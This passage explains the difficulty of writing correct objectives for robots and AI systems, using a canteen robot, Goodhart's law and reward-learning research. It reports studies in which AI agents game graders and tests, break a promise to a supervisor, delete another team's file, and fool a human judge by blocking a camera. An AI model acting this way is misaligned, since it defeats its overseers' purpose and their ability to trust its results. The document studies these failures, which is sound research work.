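- Inequality aversion: take any group of well-off people, and any two lower levels of welfare. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
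- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

Suppose the population required by the quality condition is 1,000 people with a welfare of 100. If we raise their welfare to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1, dominance addition implies that the result is at least as good. Inequality aversion implies that putting everyone at 2 would be at least as good as that, if the added group is large enough. Egalitarian dominance implies that putting everyone at 3 would be better still. So a huge population at 3 is better than 1,000 people at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

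A formula can still rank all these populations, but it must break one of the conditions. Adding up welfare breaks the quality condition, because 40,000 people at 3 have a higher total than 1,000 people at 100. Averaging welfare breaks dominance addition, because the added people pull the average down. Some philosophers accept one of these consequences, but Eckersley thinks building one into a machine would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept.

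The theorem applies to choices that change who exists. Eckersley has in mind systems such as one that helps a hospital allocate money and doctors' time, and so trades off patients' length of life, quality of life and fertility. A robot that feeds the same four diners every day makes no such choices, so the theorem doesn't affect it. Eckersley conjectures that similar theorems hold for other competing goals, such as freedom and knowledge.

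He proposes giving machines uncertain objectives. One way is to use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. At least two of the four comparisons must be left unranked, because if only one were, the other three would determine it by transitivity, and in the wrong direction. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one condition, so the four probabilities of a violation must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or higher.

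A robot that is uncertain which option is best still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could choose an option when that option is sufficiently more likely than the others to be best, and otherwise ask a person. He admits that none of the available strategies is ideal. The theorem also applies to the person's judgments, and a series of sensible answers can lead to the same contradiction.

### Soup at one table, salad at the other

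Many robots learn from a reward at each step instead of a utility for the whole outcome. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. In the standard setting the reward is Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

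In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and requires a different action in each state. A canteen robot, for instance, might have to serve soup at one table and salad at the other, with no preference about which table gets which. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for soup and salad at the left table, and *c* and *d* those for soup and salad at the right table.

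| Left table | Right table | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | *a* + *d* | Yes |
| Salad | Soup | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Soup | Soup | *a* + *c* | No |
| Salad | Salad | *b* + *d* | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable plans therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are, even if rewards from the later table are discounted.

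Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small simulated environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. They give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer may need to know exactly where the robot will work.

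*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses this result to argue that rewards are a limited notation for goals. But its claim that every finite environment contains a task that no Markov reward can express is too strong. A robot with one state and two actions has no such task, because a designer can reward either action or both.

The canteen robot's problem also has an easy fix. If the state records what the first table got, the designer can give a reward of 1 for serving something different at the second. The designer could also settle for one of the acceptable plans. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward can always single out one fixed plan, by giving +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other. But a designer who can write that reward already knows what the robot should do in every state, so the robot has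 little left to learn.

### Several goals, caution and blame

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test: the reward must rank all of a robot's possible policies correctly, because robots in complex settings rarely find the best one. They prove that when a designer combines several rewards into one, only a weighted sum passes this test. Suppose the robot can always give the daily pudding to Ana, always give it to Ben, or toss a coin each day. The average benefits to Ana and Ben are then 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. Maximin, which ranks policies by the benefit to the worse-off diner, puts the coin toss first. Under any weighted sum, the toss scores halfway between the other two policies, so it can't beat both. Rules that always put one goal first, and most rules based on thresholds, also fail the test.

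Caution about risk raises a similar problem. A designer might want a robot to choose 5 points for certain over an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Ranking the options by the average square root of the total produces this preference, 2.24 against 1.66, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow it. But Skalse and Abate prove that, with the discount factors designers normally use, no Markov reward can add up to the square root of another reward's total in every possible sequence of events. The first point adds 1 to the square root and the second adds only 0.41, so the reward for a point would have to depend on how many came before it.

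Some instructions are about what a robot could do, such as always being able to return to where it started. In a known building, a designer can list the places from which the robot could not get back and penalize entering them. But no single ordinary reward function expresses the instruction in every building.

*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a nanny robot whose reward ignores who caused the danger. A child in a lake scores −0.2 and a rescued child scores 0.5, so the robot gains 0.3 by pushing a child in and pulling the child out. Averaging the scores doesn't discourage this, because the average is 0.15 whether the robot rescues a child once or then pushes the child back in and performs a second rescue. One of the measures the paper proposes scores the whole sequence by blame, which gives 0 to the single rescue and −0.1 to the sequence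 that includes the push.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward can represent a goal, and checked the proof by computer. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, a history being everything that happens from start to finish. The preferences must meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which allows the utility of a history to split into its first step *t* and the rest *h*:

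$$u(t, h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here the discount γ may vary from step to step. Under the fifth axiom, what happens now can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse their order. The soup and salad task breaks this axiom because the better dish for the second table is whichever one the first table didn't get.

If a goal meets only the first four axioms, a designer can still reward each step by how much it raises the utility of the history so far. The robot, or whoever rewards it, may then need to remember that entire history.

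A limit on risk can violate independence, one of the original four axioms. Suppose the robot must serve as many lunches as it can while keeping the chance of a bad spill to at most 1%. A slow route has no risk and serves 40 lunches, while a fast one has a 2% risk and serves 60. The designer prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all that day. The fast route then has an overall risk of 1% and serves 30 lunches on average, against 20 for the slow one, so the designer prefers the fast route. This reversal violates independence because the coin toss affects both routes in the same way. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such limits can violate continuity as well.

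*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about animals. An animal can have many drives, such as hunger and thirst, and still have a single reward, because a fixed formula can combine them. But drives often work as minimum requirements, which are harder to combine this way. For example, an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death within a limit.

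Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a reward function has accepted all five axioms, including completeness, and should ask whether the axioms suit the goal.

### Which failures a better feature would fix

| Case | Why a simple reward fails | Would a better feature fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soup at one table, salad at the other | No record of the first dish | Yes |
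| The nanny robot | No record of who pushed the child | Yes |
| Caution about risk | No running total | Yes |
| A coin toss for the pudding | No record of how the robot chose | Yes |
| Two menus on a par | Ana has no complete ranking to copy | No |
| A 1% limit on spills | Independence fails | No |
| Dev's life before any number of puddings | Continuity fails | No |
| Populations of different sizes | The conditions contradict one another | No |

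Most of the canteen robot's earlier mistakes, such as counting grams, also came from poor features. With better features, a single number could have ranked those lunches correctly.

However, better features make learning harder. If the robot records how many puddings each of 30 diners has had this month, from 0 to 30, there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible records, and it can't learn separately what to do in each.

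Some of the failures that do come from using one number matter more than others. Giving Dev's life absolute priority would stop the robot from carrying hot soup, just as an absolute rule against harm would, and few people who saw this would insist on it. Limits on risk are common in engineering, and a designer can keep them as constraints separate from the number. The population theorem is harder to avoid, because it applies to any complete and transitive ranking, whether or not anyone writes it as a formula.

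## What happens when a robot optimizes an approximate objective

A better feature can correct many errors in an objective function, but the function is still an approximation. A robot using it may still choose a bad lunch, even if the function ranks most lunches correctly. The robot looks for the lunch with the highest score, and a lunch can score high because it is good or because the function gives it too high a score.

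In a canteen where cooks give everyone some stew and some broth, heavier trays usually hold more calories, so weight is a reasonable measure of how much people get to eat. But this depends on the cooks' habit of serving both. If a robot serving by weight alone gives some diners only stew and others only broth, a heavier tray may not hold more calories.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts his 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

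*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart means that choosing the option with the highest estimate also selects for error in the estimate. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Suppose a canteen robot estimates from video how much diners would enjoy each of 1,000 menus, and that enjoyment and the robot's errors follow bell curves of the same width. The winning menu will score about 4.6 standard deviations above average, but only half of that will be real enjoyment. The diners will still enjoy it far more than a random menu.

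Errors in the objective are more dangerous when a few of them are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. It finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

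More searching can make things worse. Suppose a camera fault gives one menu in a thousand a higher score than any real enjoyment could produce, and leaves the other menus as before.

| Menus compared | Chance that a faulty score wins | Average enjoyment of the winner, in standard deviations above the average menu |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

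A robot that compares 10,000 menus does no better than one that picks a menu at random, although the menu it picks has the highest score of all.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a robot leaves the range in which people checked the proxy. The proxy and the goal may rise together within that range but can stop doing so outside it. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sudden.

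In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot's answers, which may be better on average when they are longer because informative answers tend to be long. But padding an answer doesn't improve it. Similarly, diners often leave empty plates when they like the food, but a robot whose objective is empty plates could serve smaller portions.

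*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to score answers for a "nerdy" personality, and this model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The chatbots learned to mention these creatures. OpenAI then used some of the chatbots' answers to train new models, which mentioned the creatures too.

Adversarial Goodhart means manipulating the measure. A diner could hide bread in his pocket so that his tray looks light and the robot adds more food. The robot could also press down on the scale with its arm. It wouldn't need to understand what it was doing, because training reinforces any movement that happens to raise the reward.

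Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. The waiter robot that divides one dish of pasta among four saucers is hacking its reward, even though it doesn't tamper with the plate counter.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose the canteen robot has 10 units of effort a day to divide between making the portions equal, $w$, and keeping the kitchen clean, $h$. The true value of its work is

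$$V = \ln w + \ln h$$

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The designer forgot about hygiene, so the robot's reward is just $w$.

| Effort on portions (the reward) | Effort on hygiene | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts at $w = 2$, rewarding equal portions helps at first, because the portions are sloppy and the kitchen is already very clean. The reward keeps rising as $w$ increases, but the true value peaks when the robot divides its effort evenly. The true value returns to its starting level at $w = 8$ and falls without limit as $w$ approaches 10.

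Testing could easily miss this. If the designer checks the robot only at $w$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation between the reward and the true value is 0.95, which looks excellent. At $w$ = 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is −0.95.

### When an incomplete formula must fail

The effort example is a small case of a general result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of quantities people care about. More of any quantity is better, but they all draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, the robot can raise one quantity only by lowering another. The robot's formula counts some of the quantities and omits at least one. The score rises with each quantity the formula counts, and the robot keeps going until its score is as close as possible to the maximum.

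If the robot settles in a final state, every quantity omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could still reduce it to increase a quantity the objective includes.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be acceptable. The main theorem adds a condition, which loosely says that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of well-being, however low, if even one omitted quantity can fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete formula by any method will eventually bring people to that level or below it. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete formula that a robot can optimize fully without this result.

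Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a quantity as the value of a little more of it, divided by what it costs in shared resources:

$$\text{sensitivity of } s_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here $U$ is people's well-being and $C$ is the use of resources. It is enough that each sensitivity falls toward zero, without ever rising, as its quantity grows, that the quantities contribute separately to well-being and to resource use, and that the resources needed for one more unit of any quantity never approach zero. In the effort example, the sensitivities are $1/w$ and $1/h$. As the robot moves effort from cleaning to the portions, each unit it adds to the portions is worth less than the last, and each unit it takes from cleaning is worth more.

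Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the designers reward only the first two because they are easier to measure. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. If the website is optimized only for revenue and engagement quality, those two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. The researchers found that the total eventually dropped below its starting level whichever pair of quantities they rewarded.

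Real robots may not meet the theorem's assumptions. Training ends, and a robot arm can only move so fast. Some goals don't compete, as when a clean ladle also makes portions more accurate. The robot may also be able to reach the formula's best possible score. If the designer ignores differences of less than 5 g between trays, a robot that stays within that limit gains nothing by cleaning even less. And a health inspector would close the kitchen long before hygiene reached its minimum.

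So the theorem applies better to a powerful system that pursues a fixed formula for a long time without supervision, particularly when the formula omits something people can't live without. It doesn't predict that a canteen robot will make people arbitrarily badly off.

### Proxies that can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the true reward's expected total. A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks all the basic options correctly.

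Suppose the robot can serve a bad lunch, a decent one or an excellent one. Their true values are 0, 8 and 10, while the proxy gives them 0, 4 and 10. If the robot must serve the same lunch every day, a higher proxy score always means a better lunch. But if it can also toss a coin each day to choose between the bad lunch and the excellent one, the coin toss averages 5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot maximizing the proxy would choose the coin toss over a decent lunch every day, because the proxy gives the decent lunch only 4, although its true value is 8.

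Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable when a robot can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two is constant. A constant reward scores every policy equally, so it can't guide the robot's choices. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the robot can't randomize or has only a finite number of policies to choose from.

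The theorem proves only that some change would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The robot may never make that change. In the lunch example, the policy that scores highest on the proxy is still the excellent lunch every day.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) is more concerned with where the robot ends up. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing behavior, and points out that optimizing the proxy can break the correlation and leave people worse off than that behavior did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition, which counts such a proxy as hackable if

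$$J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$J$ is the expected true reward, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy that does best by the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the existing behavior.

The two definitions can give different results for the canteen. If a hygiene rule makes the robot spend at least 3 units of effort on cleaning, it will stop at $w = 7$, where the true value is 3.04, up from 2.77 at its starting point of $w = 2$. The diners have gained, so the proxy isn't hackable by the newer definition. It is hackable by the older definition, from Skalse and colleagues, because moving from $w = 5$ to $w = 7$ raises the reward but lowers the true value from 3.22. The newer definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to switch the robot on, but the older one also accounts for the value that the robot fails to deliver.

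### Early experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents on flawed reward functions in several simulated settings. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the intended one. In one setting, cars had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short travel times but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge from the ramp. Larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast. The behavior changed abruptly as the networks grew, so tests on the smaller ones would have given little warning.

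*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied language models in the same year. A large model played the part of human judges, and smaller models learned to imitate its scores. The researchers then optimized a chatbot's answers against the imitations. The imitated score kept rising, but the judge's score rose at first and later fell. When the chatbot produced many answers and kept the one with the highest imitated score, the change in the judge's score was close to

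$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection had moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger imitation models made the peak higher.

The paper cautioned against extrapolating these curves because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the pattern might not hold for models that could.

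### Agents that cheat

Newer models can manipulate their tests. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the score is a proxy for what the developers want. As long as the grader rewards what they want, a model that optimizes for the score behaves just like one that does what the developers intend.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

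They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. When the documents put users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in conflict, the models' behavior changed much less over the run.

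In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. When a late version of the model believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

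Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

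These rates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on the tasks. In its cybersecurity tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating. Rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating.

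More capable models don't always cheat more. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, compares several sets of tests. In two, cheating generally increased with capability, except in one company's models. In a third, it decreased. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated, and also cites a 2025 test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. Asking it not to reward hack reduced this to 70%, while asking it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

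Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% went on to cheat.

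### From software to physical robots

All of these agents are software that writes code and handles files, and they can often read or change the program that scores them. A canteen robot may not have that access, but it can still reach the scale.

The robot-like cases in Rogero's survey took place in simulations. A boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race, a simulated gripper fooled the person judging it, and a virtual body exploited a bug in its simulator to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk. The sliding would fail on a real floor, where the designers would notice at once, but pressing on a scale would work just as well in a real kitchen.

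In a well-known anecdote from 2018, a hobbyist reported on Twitter that they had trained a robot vacuum cleaner by rewarding speed and penalizing it for setting off its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. This is one person's account rather than a controlled experiment, but the mechanism is plausible.

Physical robots try things more slowly than software does, which limits how quickly they find such tricks. A robot that needs 30 seconds per attempt can make 2,880 attempts a day. If a sensor fault affects one attempt in a thousand, the robot would still encounter it about three times on the first day. Many robots also practice in simulation first, where they can make far more attempts.

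### Where the turning point lies

Optimizing an approximate objective often helps for a while. In the effort example, the robot improves the canteen until $w = 5$, and it leaves people worse off than before only once it passes $w = 8$. The chatbot's answers also improved at first under an imperfect score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this doesn't have to be luck. Suppose the designer rewards the quantities that currently have the highest sensitivities, using people's true values for those quantities. If the robot doesn't waste resources, any small enough change that raises its score then also makes people better off. At $w = 2$, effort on portions has a sensitivity of 1/2 and effort on hygiene only 1/8, so the designer should reward portions. Past $w = 5$, hygiene has the higher sensitivity, so the designer should reward it instead.

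The turning point therefore depends on how much people care about what the formula omits. If hygiene counts $k$ times as much as equal portions, the true value is $\ln w + k \ln h$, and it peaks at

$$w = \frac{10}{1 + k}$$

With $k = ¼$, the robot can go up to $w = 8$ before it starts doing damage. With $k = 3$, the limit is $w = 2.5$, so a robot that starts at $w = 2$ has almost no room for improvement. With $k = 5$, the limit is below 2, so the same robot does damage from the start.

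The turning point comes sooner when the robot wastes effort. If each extra unit of effort on portions reduces cleaning by five units, the true value falls from the start. Moving from $w = 2$ to $w = 3$ would lower hygiene from 8 to 3, and the value from 2.77 to 2.20.

When measurement errors are the problem, whether further optimization makes the result worse depends on how common very large errors are and how many options the robot compares. In the menu example, comparing 100 menus worked better than comparing 10, but comparing 1,000 worked worse. If faults affected one menu in a million, comparing 1,000 menus would be safe, because a faulty score would win only about 0.1% of the time.

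A designer who has forgotten hygiene can't calculate its sensitivity or detect the mistake from the robot's reward. Somebody has to look at the kitchen, because the reward rises by one point both between $w = 4$ and $w = 5$, when the canteen is getting better, and between $w = 8$ and $w = 9$, when it is getting worse.

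## Learning the concept from people and from language models

An experienced cook may divide lunch fairly without being able to state the rule she follows. If she follows a pattern that nobody can put into words, a robot might still learn it from examples. The robot would then have a learned objective, which it infers from what people do, choose or say instead of receiving it as a designer's formula.

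### From what people do to what they want

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and searches for the reward. In the canteen, it would go like this:

1. The robot records what the cook serves in each situation.
2. The designer lists features that might matter to her, such as differences in weight and in calories. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, but nobody knows the weights.
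3. The robot assumes that she chooses better options more often than worse ones.
4. It finds the weights that make her recorded choices most likely.
5. It uses those weights to plan its own lunches.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual form of the assumption in step 3, known as Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\bigr)$$

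$P(c)$ is the chance that a person chooses option $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how good she expects it to be. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. She makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

Suppose the cook can serve either stew for two and broth for two, or a mixture for everyone. If she cares about equal weight, serving stew and broth separately is worth 1 point more to her because it divides the weight slightly more exactly. If she cares about equal calories, the mixture is worth 1 point more. With β at 1, she serves the lunch she thinks better 73% of the time. If she serves the mixture on four days out of five, a robot that started out undecided should be 95% sure that she cares about calories. If the robot had assumed she never makes mistakes, her five choices would have ruled out both explanations.

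Researchers often prefer learning a reward to copying behavior when a machine has to outperform people or work in new surroundings, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The robot could copy the cook, but if it has learned to equalize calories, it can also divide a curry it has never seen the cook serve. It still can't learn anything that is missing from its list of features. If the list omits allergies, the robot will try to use weight and calories to explain why Dev's tray has no stew.

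### Choosing between two lunches

People can often recognize good behavior that they couldn't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. A neural network learned to score the clips so that the scores predicted people's choices. Meanwhile, the robot practiced behavior that raised its predicted score, and the researchers gave people new clips to compare.

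The formula that connects scores to answers is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where $R_A$ is the total predicted reward over clip A. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The same method can rank lunches. Suppose Chloe has missed breakfast, and 100 people who know this compare three ways of filling four 500 g trays. Ninety prefer giving everyone the mixture over giving two people stew and two people broth. Seventy-three prefer a lunch that gives Chloe extra calories over giving everyone the mixture.

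| Lunch | Score | How the score follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stew for two, broth for two | 0 | starting point |
| Mixture for everyone | 2.2 | ln(90/10) above the first lunch |
| Extra calories for Chloe | 3.2 | ln(73/27) above the mixture |

The scores also predict that about 96% of people would prefer the lunch with extra calories for Chloe to the one with stew for two, although nobody made that comparison. The robot that weighed trays couldn't tell these lunches apart.

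To score a new lunch, the robot has to connect the judges' answers to something it can observe. Suppose Chloe misses breakfast one day in four. The judges know which days, but the robot sees only the trays. It finds that the judges prefer the mixture 75% of the time, so it serves the mixture every day, even on the days when she is hungry.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer 10% of the questions at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers also let people say that they couldn't compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the data. So if Ana says that two menus are on a par, the network learns nothing from her answer and still gives each menu a number.

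The method works well for movements that are easy to judge but hard to describe. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

### What the state of a room reveals

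A robot can learn about a person's preferences even when nobody demonstrates or compares anything. In Shah and colleagues' method, the robot observes a room where the vase is still whole after Alice has been walking around for some time. For each reward function Alice might have, the robot works out how she would probably have behaved and how likely that behavior would be to leave the room in its present state. It adopts the reward function that makes this state most likely.

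Suppose that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would walk through it on half of her trips. The chance that it was still whole after ten trips would then be about one in a thousand, so a robot that finds it whole can conclude that she does care. The robot can infer much less from dust on the vase, since dust collects without any effort by Alice.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grids. In one, the robot had no stated task but found two apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and picked more. A penalty for side effects could not have led it to do this, because such penalties only discourage change. In another grid, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and later gave it the remaining battery. It also inferred that she didn't want batteries, because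 the room would have looked almost the same if she had been trying to get rid of them.

The method failed when the vase stood far from Alice's usual route but directly on the robot's. A vase that Alice would pass on only 1% of her trips would probably survive ten trips even if she didn't care about it. The robot therefore learned almost nothing from finding the vase intact, and broke it.

The robot in these tests also had an exact model of how its world worked and a handwritten list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. Its method could reproduce a particular skill in a simulated robot from a single state in an expert's performance.

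The robot's inferences about what people want can also conflict with their instructions. If Alice asks it to tidy a messy room, the robot could infer from the mess that she doesn't mind mess. Shah and Krasheninnikov added the inferred reward to the stated one, using a number to set the balance, but thought the robot should ideally ask Alice.

A robot can learn much more about cleanliness than about justice from the state of a canteen, because a fair division of food and an unfair one can leave the same stack of empty trays after lunch. It could also mistake an existing injustice for something people want. If diners on free meals have always used a separate hatch, the robot could conclude that people want to keep it.

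### The same behavior, opposite wishes

The toy train is a small case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wishes into behavior, including her biases and mistakes. The robot observes her behavior, π, and has to find both her reward function $R$ and her planner $p$ from

$$p(R) = \pi$$

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every possible reward function, some planner (a way of turning a reward function into actions) would produce exactly the observed behavior. If a cook gives Ana the largest helping every day, the cook may want to favor Ana and be doing it well, or may want equal helpings and be doing it badly.

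| What the cook wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Ana to have the most | She succeeds |
| Equal helpings | She misjudges how much Ana's deep bowl holds |
| Ana to have the least | She always does the opposite of what would achieve it |
| Nothing in particular | She would serve lunch this way whatever she wanted |

Watching a person for longer doesn't help the robot narrow down her reward function, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what she would do in every situation. The robot therefore can't rule out doing great damage, because whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function.

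Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. Reversing both the cook's wishes and the way she acts on them leaves her behavior unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

This reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, because it adds only two minus signs. The explanation in which she wants nothing is simpler than any realistic account of her biases. These claims cover only "reasonable" computer languages, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

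The robot therefore needs assumptions that it can't get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. People make such assumptions about one another and often agree about who is being irrational. One such assumption, Boltzmann rationality, rules out the possibility that the cook gets everything backward, but it treats her mistakes as random. If she overfills deep bowls every day, the robot will learn that people with deep bowls should get more.

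Tan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A robot could then give more weight to what the cook serves on a quiet day than to what she serves in a rush. This assumption is better, but it wouldn't correct a misjudgment she also makes on quiet days. The problem affects comparisons too, because answering a question is also behavior, and people can answer wrongly in systematic ways.

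### What the judges can't see

People can reward only what they notice. In one of OpenAI's tests, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so the person watching thought it had succeeded. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

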